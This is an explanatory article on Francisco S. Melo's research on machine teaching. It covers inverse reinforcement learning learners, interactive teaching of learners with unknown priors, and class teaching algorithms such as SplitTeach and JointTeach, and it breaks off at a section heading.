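# Francisco S. Melo's work on machine teaching and interactive teaching of learners

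## What machine teaching is and how demonstrations are chosen for a known learner

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples that lead a given learner to a target the teacher already knows, using as few examples or as little effort as possible. The target may be a rule for sorting rocks, a number, or a way of carrying out a task. This reverses ordinary machine learning, in which the learner starts with data and looks for a target that fits them.

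Francisco S. Melo is a professor of computer science at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and a senior researcher at INESC-ID. He has worked on machine teaching, mainly for tutoring and education, with Manuel Lopes, Carla Guerra and Rustam Zayanov. The learner might be a student doing algebra or a trainee assembling a machine, and the teacher might be a program that selects what to show them.

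A teacher who knows the answer can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a learner who has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below the cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. To locate it to within 0.001, a learner who receives random labelled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner who chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time, and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above, even if the required accuracy is one millionth. The teacher has to use examples because, in the cases of interest, the learner can learn only from them. A geologist, for instance, may know exactly where one class of rock ends and another begins, but has to teach this by showing rocks.

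The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples needed to teach a given target to a given learner. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, first defined it more strictly, as the worst case over a whole class of possible targets, and required the examples to work for any learner whose answer fits the data. That requirement stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, but it can also make teaching take many examples. Suppose one possible rule labels every item positive, and each of the others labels exactly one item negative. To teach the all-positive rule, the teacher must show every item, because each example rules out only one other rule. If the all-positive rule is removed from the class, one example is enough to teach any remaining rule.

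### Tasks with several steps

Much of the early theory dealt with classification. The standard model for tasks that involve a sequence of actions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

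An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learner sees a demonstration, which is a set of state-action pairs or a whole trajectory, infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, and then acts on that reward. The inference never has a unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Two rewards with the same optimal policy in a given MDP are policy-equivalent, and a teacher who cares about behaviour can accept any reward that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

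Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, write the teacher's problem accordingly:

minimise effort(D) subject to π\*(r(D)) = π\*(r\*)

D is the demonstration, r(D) is the reward that the learner infers from it, r\* is the true reward, and π\*(r) is the optimal policy for a reward r. Effort can be measured as the number of state-action pairs in D. Their small example has five states. From state 1, action b leads to state 3, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while action a leads to state 2. From state 2, action b leads to state 5, which gives a reward of 2 at every step, and action a leads to state 4, which gives no reward. If the discount factor γ is above 0.5, the best policy from state 1 is to go through state 2 to state 5. The choice of action makes no difference in states 3, 4 and 5, so the shortest sufficient demonstration has two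 pairs: a in state 1 and b in state 2. The teacher would succeed even if the learner inferred a reward of 7 for state 5, because the learner's policy would still be optimal.

### Choosing demonstrations by what they rule out

In a larger task, the teacher cannot try every possible set of demonstrations. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave the first teaching algorithm for IRL learners, and Melo's later work builds on it.

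They assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, such as the type of terrain, and that the learner knows the features but not the weights w. Let μ(s,a) stand for the discounted amount of each feature that an agent meets if it takes action a in state s and follows the teacher's policy afterwards. The value of that action is then w·μ(s,a). When an optimal teacher takes a in s, the learner can conclude that a is at least as good as every alternative b:

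w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

Each such inequality rules out all possible weights on one side of a plane through the origin, but never the true weights. The teacher measures how much of the space remains by drawing many weight vectors at random from a bounded box and calculating the fraction that satisfy every inequality so far. The score G(D) is minus that fraction, so it rises towards zero as the learner's uncertainty shrinks.

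The teacher selects demonstrations greedily. For each possible start state, it computes how much a demonstration from that state would raise G, then picks the state with the largest increase. If several optimal trajectories start there, the teacher samples some of them and keeps the one with the highest score. It adds that trajectory to the demonstration set and repeats the search until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

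A learner gains most from demonstrations in which the teacher chooses between routes with similar total penalties. Suppose a learner has to cross a map of light and dark squares and knows only that a step on each kind carries a penalty between 0 and 1. All pairs of penalties are equally likely, and there is no discounting. The true penalties are 0.5 for light and 0.9 for dark. If the teacher first takes a route of 3 light squares rather than one of 5 dark squares, 70% of the possible pairs remain, because most pairs would have led to the same choice. If the teacher instead takes 5 light squares rather than 3 dark ones, with totals of 2.5 and 2.7, only 30% remain. If the teacher then takes 3 dark squares rather than 6 light ones, with totals of 2.7 and 3.0, only 5% remain, and the learner knows that the penalty for a dark step is between 1.67 and 2 times the penalty for a light one.

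The learner still cannot tell costs of 0.5 and 0.9 from costs of 0.25 and 0.45, but the difference does not affect the choice of route.

Greedy selection works tolerably well because a demonstration never removes more possibilities when it comes later than it would have removed earlier. For example, the preference for 3 light squares over 5 dark ones removes 30% of the possibilities if shown first, but none if shown after the preference for 5 light over 3 dark, because the learner could already have deduced it. For quantities with this property of diminishing returns, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Cakmak and Lopes state the bound for G itself, which cannot be right as written, because G is negative and 63% of the best score would be higher than the best score.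 The bound makes sense for the volume removed, 1 + G(D), where it means that the greedy teacher removes at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would remove. On the map of light and dark squares, the best two demonstrations remove 95% of the possibilities, so the greedy teacher is guaranteed to remove at least about 60%, and it in fact finds the best two.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm in simulation on four navigation tasks. Two had a single goal and two kinds of terrain, with equal costs in one task and unequal costs in the other. The algorithm needed only one demonstration for each, which it started at the point where two quite different routes were almost equally good. In the other two tasks, which had two goals, it started demonstrations about midway between the goals, or nearer the more valuable one if their values differed. These tasks needed more than one demonstration,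 because a learner could take a single one to mean that the teacher wanted to avoid the other goal.

For comparison, an IRL learner received demonstrations that were also optimal but started at random places. To reach similar performance, it needed about 16 times as many demonstrations in the terrain tasks and about 8 times as many in the two-goal tasks. This difference came entirely from where the demonstrations started. The exact ratios will not carry over to other tasks, because these are small grids with three features.

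### From volumes to constraints

A small remaining volume does not guarantee good behaviour. The learner who has narrowed the cost ratio to between 1.67 and 2 can still make the wrong choice between 7 light squares and 4 dark ones, because the right choice depends on whether the ratio is above 1.75. Brown and Niekum (2019) raised this objection and two others in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Random sampling estimates volumes badly when there are many features. And if the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two resulting inequalities together form an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm calculates that no uncertainty is left and stops, even when the slice contains many different rewards.

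Their alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not use volumes. The teacher lists all the inequalities that make the target policy optimal, then uses linear programming to remove those that follow from the rest, as "3 light over 5 dark" follows from "5 light over 3 dark". The teacher then repeatedly adds the trajectory that covers the most remaining inequalities, until all are covered. This is an instance of the set-cover problem. Goldman and Kearns had already reduced the search for the shortest lesson in classification to the same problem.

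Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with 8 features, and let the volume method run until no further demonstration lowered its estimate. It stopped after 5 to 8 state-action pairs on average, depending on the number of samples, and the learner then chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. SCOT used about 17 pairs and left 0.7% of actions wrong, so the volume method's lessons were often too short. SCOT also ran in about a second, while the volume method took from nine minutes to nearly three hours. Melo and Lopes adopted Brown and Niekum's approach in their 2021 work.

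SCOT covers one environment and one kind of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several of each. Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can compare two trajectories, correct the learner's attempt, or stop it partway. All of these turn into linear inequalities on the weights, so they can be measured on one scale.

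Which type of feedback constrains the reward most depends on how much feedback the learner receives. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because a demonstration shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative at each state along the way, while a comparison yields one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons constrain the reward most, because they can also rank two poor trajectories, while demonstrations only show that the best behaviour is better than the rest. This extra information is of little use in a single environment, since a full set of optimal demonstrations already determines the policy there. It matters when the learner moves to a different environment, where a route that was second-best becomes the best one available.

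Larian and colleagues also proved that one environment may not be enough, however much feedback the teacher gives in it. If every route on a map crosses exactly two dark squares, the learner cannot work out the penalty for a dark square from that map alone. Their algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT), first picks a few environments that together provide all the needed inequalities, then picks feedback within those environments. In each of 10 runs, they generated 50 layouts of a small grid and held back 10 for testing. Rewards taught by HSCOT led to no loss on the held-back layouts and almost none in a second set of grids with lava to avoid. The same amount of feedback, spread at random over the environments, did worse in both. The teacher in these tests knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to later work.

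### What the teacher has to know

All these methods assume that the teacher knows how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues show how much this matters, using the example of a learner that has to find the slope of a line through the origin. If the slope is 2 and the learner fits the line by ordinary least squares, the teacher can show the single point (1, 2). Many learning programs instead use ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero to guard against overfitting. With a penalty of 1, such a learner would estimate a slope of 1 from (1, 2). To teach it the slope of 2 with one point, the teacher has to show a point off the line, such as (1, 4).

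To teach an IRL learner, the teacher must also know which transition probabilities the learner works with and which reward it will settle on when several fit. In the method of Cakmak and Lopes, the learner must compute the feature totals μ, which it cannot do without knowing the teacher's policy or being able to sample from it. Melo and Lopes consider this often unrealistic, because the policy is what the lesson is meant to convey. Their own learner uses only the demonstrated pairs. It looks for state values under which each demonstrated action leads to better states than the alternatives do, by some fixed margin, and derives the reward from those values. But their teacher still has to know that the learner follows this procedure. Zhu and colleagues also describe a teacher who needs less knowledge, treating the learner as a black box and observing only how well each set of examples worked.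 For multi-step tasks, *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2024) studies a teacher who has no access to the learner's model or policy.

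## Teaching a learner whose prior beliefs or learning rule are unknown

A teacher rarely knows what a student already believes or how the student revises those beliefs. Learner mismatch is the difference between the learner the teacher assumes and the actual one. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why tutoring programs make so little use of machine teaching. They studied the effects of mismatch on a very simple task, in which the learner estimates a single number.

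### Teaching one number

The number is the mean μ\* of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), such as the average rent in a city. The learner starts with a belief about μ\* that is itself a bell curve, with centre μ₀ and precision τ₀. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a confident learner has a high τ₀. Each example is a single value x, such as one rent, and has precision τ. A Bayesian learner averages the old estimate and the new example, weighting each by its precision:

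μ₁ = (τ₀μ₀ + τx)/(τ₀ + τ)

A teacher who knows μ₀ and τ₀ can work out which example will bring the learner exactly to μ\*:

x₁ = ((τ₀ + τ)μ\* − τ₀μ₀)/τ

Suppose the average rent is 1,000 dollars a month, the learner expects 800, and both precisions are 1. If the teacher shows a rent of 1,200, the learner's estimate moves halfway from 800 to 1,200, so one example is enough to bring it to 1,000. The teacher can then keep showing 1,000, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

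If the learner actually expected 600, the teacher still shows 1,200, and the learner ends up at 900. The teacher believes the lesson has succeeded and shows 1,000 from then on, so the error after n examples is −200/(n+1). It is 50 dollars after three examples and 10 dollars after nineteen, and it never reaches zero. In general, the error is τ₀Δ/(τ₀ + nτ), where Δ is the true prior mean minus the assumed one.

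A wrong guess about the learner's prior can still be better than none. If the teacher had shown 1,000 every time, the error would have been −400/(n+1). But a teacher who assumed a prior of 1,400 would have shown a rent of 600 first and doubled that error to −800/(n+1).

Mistakes about the learner's confidence have a similar effect. If the teacher knows that the learner expects 600 but assumes a precision of 1 when it is really 3, the teacher shows 1,400 and the learner moves only to 800. The error after n examples is −800/(n+3). The two kinds of mistake can also cancel. A teacher who assumes a prior of 800 with precision 2 will show 1,400, which is right for a learner with a prior of 600 and precision 1. The teacher needs to know how strongly the prior pulls the learner away from the target, which is the precision times the prior's distance from the target.

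Finally, the learner may follow a different rule altogether. Melo and colleagues consider a Robbins–Monro learner, who moves a fraction αₙ of the way towards each new example:

μₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ)μₙ + αₙxₙ₊₁

The fractions get smaller over time, but slowly enough that the learner can still reach any value. The Bayesian learner is a special case, with αₙ = τ/(τ₀ + (n+1)τ). Melo and colleagues assume that n times αₙ approaches a constant K no greater than 1, and prove that the error still converges to zero, but it can do so more slowly than for the Bayesian learner. If K is ½, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

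### Asking the learner

In interactive teaching, the teacher checks the learner's current state between examples and adapts the next one. The method of Melo and colleagues is a loop:

1. Ask the learner for their current estimate.
2. Replace the assumed mean with the answer, uₙ.
3. Show the example xₙ₊₁ = (τd + n + 1)μ\* − (τd + n)uₙ, where τd is the teacher's assumed value of τ₀/τ.
4. Return to step 1.

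In the rent example, the learner answers 600, the teacher shows 1,400, and the learner moves straight to the target of 1,000. Later examples have to overshoot by more to correct the same error, because a learner who has seen more rents moves less with each new one. If the learner is at 990 after nine examples, the tenth has to be 1,100 to bring the learner to 1,000.

The loop also works when the teacher assumes the wrong learning rule. For example, a learner might start with a guess of 600 but give it no weight and average the rents seen so far. The teacher, still assuming equal precisions, shows 1,400, and the learner's estimate jumps to 1,400. The next three rents are 200, 1,600 and 733, which bring the average to 800, then 1,067, then 983. A teacher who asked for the learner's estimate only at the start would have shown 1,400 and then 1,000 three times, leaving the learner at 1,100. In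 general, each round of the loop multiplies the expected error by a factor that approaches 1 − K. Without interaction the factor approaches 1, so progress slows almost to a stop.

### Noisy answers

People don't report their estimates exactly, so Melo and colleagues add random noise wₙ to each answer. Much depends on their assumption that this noise shrinks to zero as teaching goes on. They interpret the noise as either imperfect communication or the result of questioning a population of learners with different priors. The assumption is reasonable for a population, because learners who see the same examples come to agree. But there is no obvious reason why someone who communicates imperfectly should become steadily more exact.

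Their formula has a consequence that they do not draw. For a Bayesian learner whose precisions the teacher has right, the error after each round is

μₙ₊₁ − μ\* = −((τd + n)/(τd + n + 1)) wₙ

All earlier errors disappear, but almost all of the noise in the learner's latest answer passes into its estimate. Suppose that after nine examples the learner's estimate is correct, at 1,000, but it reports 1,050. The teacher shows a rent of 500 to correct the apparent error, and the learner's estimate drops to about 955.

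If the noise stays the same size, it never averages out, and the non-interactive teacher eventually does better. With a typical noise of 20 dollars, the interactive teacher's typical error after n examples is 20n/(n+1). The non-interactive teacher who assumed 800 instead of 600 has an error of 200/(n+1), which is smaller after more than ten examples.

The non-interactive error falls as 1/n, so for the interactive teacher to keep its advantage, the noise in the learner's answers must fall at least that fast, not just shrink to zero. A Bayesian learner who answers with a random draw from their own belief would not meet this condition, since the spread of that belief falls only as 1/√n. Melo and colleagues show that the interactive error converges faster "in expectation", but overestimates and underestimates cancel in an expected error, so it can be zero while the typical error is large.

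With this particular learner, the teacher can fix the problem by asking less often. If the teacher asks once, hears 650 instead of 600, shows 1,350, and then shows 1,000 from then on, the error is −50/(n+1), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. This works only if the learner really is Bayesian with the assumed precisions, so a teacher who is unsure of the learning rule has more reason to keep asking.

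### Simulated and human students

In a simulation where both teachers assumed the wrong prior for a Bayesian student and the student's answers were noisy, the interactive teacher needed 4 examples to reach the error that the non-interactive teacher reached after 20. The size of this advantage depends on the noise. In the rent example, the non-interactive teacher's error after 20 examples is about 9.5 dollars, and the interactive teacher would match it after 4 only if the noise in the student's last answer was typically about 12 dollars or less.

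Melo and colleagues then tested the method on 62 engineering students, who had to learn the average monthly rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. Each student did this for three cities in random order, with target rents of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 dollars. In each round the student gave a guess and then saw an example rent. The rounds for a city ended when the guess was within 50 dollars of the target, or after 30 rounds.

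The students were divided among three conditions:

- 22 students had the interactive teacher, which used each guess to calculate the next rent. The program changed each rent by a random 1 to 10 dollars to make it more believable, and never went below 100 dollars.
- 20 students saw rents drawn at random from a bell curve around the target, with a standard deviation of 300 dollars.
- 20 students had the non-interactive teacher, which used their first three guesses to estimate their prior and ignored the rest.

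Students in all three conditions had learned the target by round 30, but those with the interactive teacher had smaller errors on average and differed less from one another. The comparison with random rents had a p-value of 0.00004 at round 8 and 0.015 at round 30. For the comparison with the non-interactive teacher, the values were 0.03 and 0.006. A strict correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125, which each comparison meets in only one of the two rounds.

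The comparison with the non-interactive teacher is the more informative one, because that teacher also asked questions at the start. If the students had been Bayesian learners with the assumed precisions, a few early answers would have been nearly enough. But further questions helped, which suggests that the students learned in some other way, as the loop is meant to handle.

Melo and colleagues also conclude that mismatch makes a non-interactive teacher no different from a random sampler, though the evidence for this is weaker. They report a smaller gap between the non-interactive and random conditions than between the interactive and non-interactive ones, but give no test of it. The conclusion also does not follow from their model, in which the error of a mismatched teacher falls as 1/n while the error from random examples falls only as 1/√n.

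The study also differs from ordinary teaching. The program told students that the rents were real, but in the interactive condition it calculated them to move the student's guess. A teacher who must use true examples has less freedom. Even with invented rents, the minimum of 100 dollars could get in the way. If a student guesses 1,000 dollars in the 500-dollar city, the formula with equal precisions gives a first rent of zero. A sequence like 1,400, 200, 1,600 may also teach the average well but give a false impression of how much rents vary. The task avoids this problem because the target is a single number.

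### Groups and classification

*Interactive Teaching with Groups of Unknown Bayesian Learners* (Guerra, Melo and Lopes, 2021) extends the approach to groups. Guerra de Azevedo's doctoral thesis under Melo and Lopes, *Interactive machine teaching with unknown human learners* (2024), describes teaching a class either as a whole or in subgroups based on the students' priors. She ran three user studies on the task of estimating a mean. According to Sampaio's notice of her doctoral research examination, *Prova de Tópicos de Investigação* (2018), two studies were with individual learners, one with weak priors and the other with strong priors, and the third was with groups. Interactive teaching improved learning in all three compared with classical machine teaching.

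The rent example shows why splitting a class might help. If one learner expects 600 and another expects 800, the first needs to see 1,400 to reach the target and the second needs to see 1,200. A compromise of 1,300 takes them to 950 and 1,050. With all precisions equal to 1, the gap between them after n shared examples is 200/(n+1), whichever examples the teacher chooses. Even by questioning the learners, the teacher therefore cannot bring both to the target with a finite number of shared examples. *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, which covers students who differ in their starting points and learning rates, also recommends a split. Its experiments suggest that grouping similar students together gives a good balance between the students' workload and the teacher's.

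The online abstract of *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* mentions an extension to classification, but the published paper does not contain one. Guerra, Melo and Lopes later developed a separate classification method in *Teaching Unknown Learners to Classify via Feature Importance* (2021). The task is to judge from a food's label whether it is nutritious. The teacher asks how much weight the learner gives to each item on the label, such as sugar or fat, and infers a small set of past examples that would have produced those weights. It adds the examples it has shown since, and chooses the next one to minimize the learner's expected future errors.

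Over 100 simulated runs, this teacher brought the error below 20% after 5 examples, while random selection and an earlier interactive method each needed about 15. It still did better than both when the learner named only the most important feature, a more realistic question for a person. The simulated learners used logistic regression, as the teacher assumed, so only their prior knowledge was unknown. In her thesis, Guerra de Azevedo also tested the method with people, using food labels and breast cancer images, and again found that the interactive approach taught faster.

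### When the learner is a black box

All the teachers above have some model of the learner, even if parts of it are wrong. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) asked what a teacher can do without one, assuming only that the learner always chooses a rule that fits every example so far. They proved that, in the worst case, a teacher who cannot interact with such a learner does no better than one who provides random examples.

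One of their constructions shows why. It has 20,000 items, each with 10,000 measurements. Half of the items have only positive measurements and belong to the positive class, and the other half have only negative ones and belong to the negative class. The learner chooses a cut-off on just one measurement. If the teacher knew which one, it would only have to show the two items closest to zero on that measurement, one from each class. But each measurement has a different closest pair, and every positive item is the lowest of the positive items on some measurement. If the teacher leaves that item out, a learner who uses that measurement can set the cut-off too high and get the item wrong. The same holds for negative items, so a teacher who doesn't know the measurement has to show all 20,000.

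Interaction makes a large difference. In the interactive method of Dasgupta and colleagues, the teacher quizzes the learner on every item after each batch of examples. Every item starts with a small weight, and the teacher doubles the weights of the items that the learner got wrong until those weights add up to at least 1. An item becomes a teaching example once its weight passes a threshold that the teacher drew at random beforehand, so items that the learner keeps getting wrong are the most likely to appear. The expected number of examples is at most

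(1 + t log₂(2|X|)) · ln(|H|/δ)

Here t is the teaching dimension, |X| is the number of items, |H| is the number of rules the learner can choose from, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. In the construction above, t is 2, and there are at most seven different rules for any one measurement. With δ at 10%, the bound is about 134 examples, compared with 20,000 without interaction.

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, in some cases, a teacher with no knowledge of the learner must either show or ask about every item. They consider their method better suited to machines than to people, and used it to shrink training sets. In one test, a standard classifier trained on 19 of 4,000 points came within one percentage point of its accuracy on the full set. The rent teacher needs only one question per round because it assumes more about the learner, namely that a single number describes the learner's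 state and that each example moves this number in a known direction.

### Teaching and estimating at the same time

A teacher who knows the learning rule but not the learner's starting point could examine the learner before teaching. The teacher in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2018) gives the learner exams to estimate its state. Martin-Urcelay, Rozell and Bloch (2025), in *Online Machine Teaching under Learner Uncertainty*, show that a separate examination phase can waste time and that teaching and estimating together is better.

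Their learner is a program that classifies items using a list of weights, which it adjusts after each example by gradient descent with a fixed step size. The teacher keeps an estimate of these weights and a measure of its uncertainty, and chooses the example that should reduce the learner's squared error the most. When the teacher is very unsure, it favours examples along the directions of greatest uncertainty. As its estimate improves, it favours examples that move the learner towards the target.

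Martin-Urcelay and colleagues proved that the learner's expected squared error then falls exponentially, even if the teacher never receives an answer. The Bayesian learner's error, by contrast, falls only as 1/n when the teacher has the prior wrong, because that learner takes smaller and smaller steps and the effect of its starting point lingers. With a fixed step size, each example removes a fixed share of that effect in the direction of the example, so the teacher's initial ignorance soon stops mattering.

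The learner's answers speed up teaching further, even if their noise is constant. The teacher combines them using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something from imprecise measurements. The filter predicts the learner's state from the learning rule, compares the prediction with the answer, and corrects it by an amount that depends on how reliable each is. The 2018 loop instead replaces its estimate with the latest answer, however noisy. A filter would let the rent teacher average out constant noise if the teacher knew how the learner updates.

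In simulations, Martin-Urcelay and colleagues compared their method with a teacher who examined the learner before teaching. A short examination left that teacher with a poor estimate and slow progress, while a long one took many rounds in which the learner learned nothing, and the teacher never caught up. They also had a teacher with a Spanish word list teach a program to tell positive from negative words in Italian. The program was as accurate after 50 words chosen by the teacher as after 1,000 random words.

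The Italian test also showed a weakness of the filter. The method assumes that the Spanish and Italian representations of words are rotated or mirrored versions of each other, which is only approximately true. The learner's accuracy dipped at one point, and Martin-Urcelay and colleagues suspect that the teacher had assigned too little uncertainty to a wrong estimate. The dip became smaller when they increased the uncertainty the filter assigned to its own predictions, so that it gave more weight to the learner's answers.

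## Teaching multi-step tasks to learners who differ or whose policy is hidden

Two learners who expect different rents cannot both reach the exact target from the same examples, but the teacher can bring both as close to it as necessary by showing more examples. In *No Learner Left Behind* (2017), Zhu, Liu and Lopes worked out how many examples this takes. For a class of learners who estimate a mean, the number depends on the distance between the two most extreme learners, not on the size of the class. If the priors range from 600 to 800 dollars, all precisions are 1, and everyone has to end up within 20 dollars of the target, four shared examples are enough for a class of any size.

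Splitting the class can reduce the total number of examples needed. One example is enough for learners whose priors lie within 80 dollars of each other, so the teacher could divide this class into three groups and show each group one rent. Zhu, Liu and Lopes also simulated 1,000 learners who fit a line by ridge regression, with penalties between 0.1 and 10. Teaching everyone together took 45 examples, and teaching each learner separately would have taken 1,000. The best division had 12 groups of similar learners and used one example per group. Random groups did not help because each was about as varied as the whole class.

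In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) asked whether a teacher can also teach a task with several steps by giving the same demonstration to several different learners. Melo and Lopes extended the analysis in 2021 and found that this approach, called class teaching, can fail however many examples the teacher shows.

### When one reward calls for different actions

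In state 1 of Melo and Lopes's five-state task, action b leads to a reward of 1 in state 3, and action a leads through state 2 to a reward of 2 in state 5. Action a always works in state 1 for learner A, but for learner B it works with probability p and otherwise leaves B in state 1.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the route to state 3 is worth 4 to either learner, measured from state 1. The route to state 5 is worth 6.4 to A, but less to B, who may need several attempts to get past state 1. For B, the two routes are equally good when

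p = (1 − γ)/γ

which is 0.25 here. (The 2019 version put the threshold at about 0.42, because it left out the discount on the route to state 3.) If the action works less than a quarter of the time, the same reward makes a the right action for A and b the right action for B.

No demonstration can teach both learners. If the teacher shows a in state 1, B learns to keep trying an action that usually fails. If the teacher shows b, A learns to settle for the smaller reward. If the teacher leaves out state 1 and shows only b in state 2, both learners infer that state 5 is better than state 4 and give all other states the same reward as state 5. They then have no reason to prefer either action in state 1.

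A difference in discount factors has the same effect. A learner with a discount factor of 0.01 should go to state 3, because the reward there comes one step sooner, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 should go to state 5.

In Proposition 1, Melo and Lopes generalize from such cases. If the true reward gives two learners different optimal policies, then "in general" no common demonstration can teach that reward to both. In Corollary 1, they state without that qualification that class teaching is possible only if the two optimal policies are the same.

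The corollary is too strong, because another of their examples contradicts it. The example has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. In s₀, the action that takes learner A to s₁ takes learner B to s₂, and vice versa. The teacher demonstrates a single pair, action a₁ in state s₁. Both learners infer that s₁ is better than s₂, and they recover the same reward, which is 1 in s₀ and s₁ and slightly less in s₂. They then choose different actions in s₀, because each picks the one that leads it to s₁.

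Melo and Lopes present this as a negative result because the same demonstration produced two different policies. But if the reward that both learners recovered is the one the teacher wanted to teach, then one demonstration has taught the whole class. Both learners act optimally, even though their optimal policies differ.

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that if s₀ is missing from the demonstration, the learners will be indifferent between their actions there. That is true of state 1 in the five-state task but not of s₀ here, because the learners can also infer from the example in s₁ which of the states reachable from s₀ is better. Different optimal policies therefore mean only that a shared demonstration is not guaranteed to work. To find out whether one that works exists, the teacher has to calculate what each learner would infer. Lopes and Melo originally stated the corollary as "if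 and only if", and the 2021 version keeps only the direction that this example refutes.

### SplitTeach and JointTeach

Melo and Lopes propose two algorithms for classes that may not be able to share a full lesson. SplitTeach first computes the shortest lesson for each learner, using the constraint method of Brown and Niekum. The teacher shows the whole class the state-action pairs that appear in every one of these lessons, then gives each learner their remaining pairs individually. Each learner sees their complete lesson, and in a class of L learners each shared pair saves L − 1 repetitions.

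JointTeach gives the whole class one compromise demonstration. For any candidate demonstration, the teacher can calculate which reward each learner would infer, which policy would follow, and how much true reward that policy would lose compared with the learner's best policy. JointTeach searches for the demonstration with the smallest sum of squared losses. The search can get stuck at a demonstration that is better only than similar ones, so Melo and Lopes suggest starting it from a solution that suits one of the learners, or from an average.

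They tested both algorithms in six simulated scenarios:

- brushing teeth, where one learner cannot hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time
- adding two-digit numbers, where one learner tends to forget the carried digit unless they write it down
- random MDPs with 5 to 20 states
- the five-state task, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.01
- a three-state task with a direct and an indirect route to the goal
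- brushing teeth with three learners, two of whom cannot hold both objects

Effort is the number of pairs the teacher shows, divided by the number of states. Individual lessons and SplitTeach had no loss in any scenario.

| Scenario | Effort, individual lessons | Effort, SplitTeach | Effort, JointTeach | Loss, JointTeach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Addition | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
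| Random MDPs | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Different discounts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Two routes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Three learners | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Melo and Lopes write that SplitTeach saved no effort in the addition and discount scenarios, but their table shows savings in both. In the discount scenario, each learner needs two pairs, and both need b in state 2, so individual lessons take four pairs and SplitTeach takes three. Dividing by the five states gives 0.8 and 0.6, as in the table. The mistaken sentence may be left over from the 2019 version, whose table showed no savings in either scenario.

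JointTeach took the least effort but lost value in all six scenarios, although one loss was small enough to round to zero. In that scenario, a lesson that suits the far-sighted learner sends the short-sighted one the wrong way, but the short-sighted learner discounts the future so heavily that it loses only about 0.01. Teaching the whole class as if they were copies of one learner takes the same effort as JointTeach, so it is a fairer comparison. JointTeach did better than this in four scenarios. With random MDPs, for instance, it lost 2.0, while lessons designed for one of the two learners lost at least 4.1. In the addition and discount scenarios, it only matched the better of the two single-learner lessons.

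### Learners who see different features

Melo and Lopes assume that all learners can represent the true reward, even if they describe it with different features. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied what happens when a learner cannot represent the true reward because it does not perceive everything the reward depends on. For example, a human driver may care about things that a car's distance sensors do not register.

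Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent must move left or right at every step. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75. But the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. It tries to match how often the teacher visits that cell, and it could do so equally well by going to the left-hand end, where the average reward is −0.75.

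A teacher who knows this and wants to limit the worst outcome can do better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. If the teacher goes to the middle and moves between the third and fourth cells, the average reward is only 0.25. But the learner's worst misreading is then to move between the second and third cells, which gives −0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called the teaching risk:

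ρ = max w\*·v, over all v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see

Here w\* contains the true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and v is a difference in features that the learner cannot perceive. If the learner exactly matches the teacher in the features it does perceive, its loss is at most ρ times the distance between its true feature totals and the teacher's. In the row of cells, ρ is 1, the highest possible value, because the only cell the learner can recognize has no reward. Teaching the learner to recognize the right-hand cell as well would lower ρ to about 0.77. Haug and colleagues propose a teacher who does this repeatedly, each time adding the feature that lowers ρ most, and who also gives demonstrations.

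### When the teacher cannot see the policy

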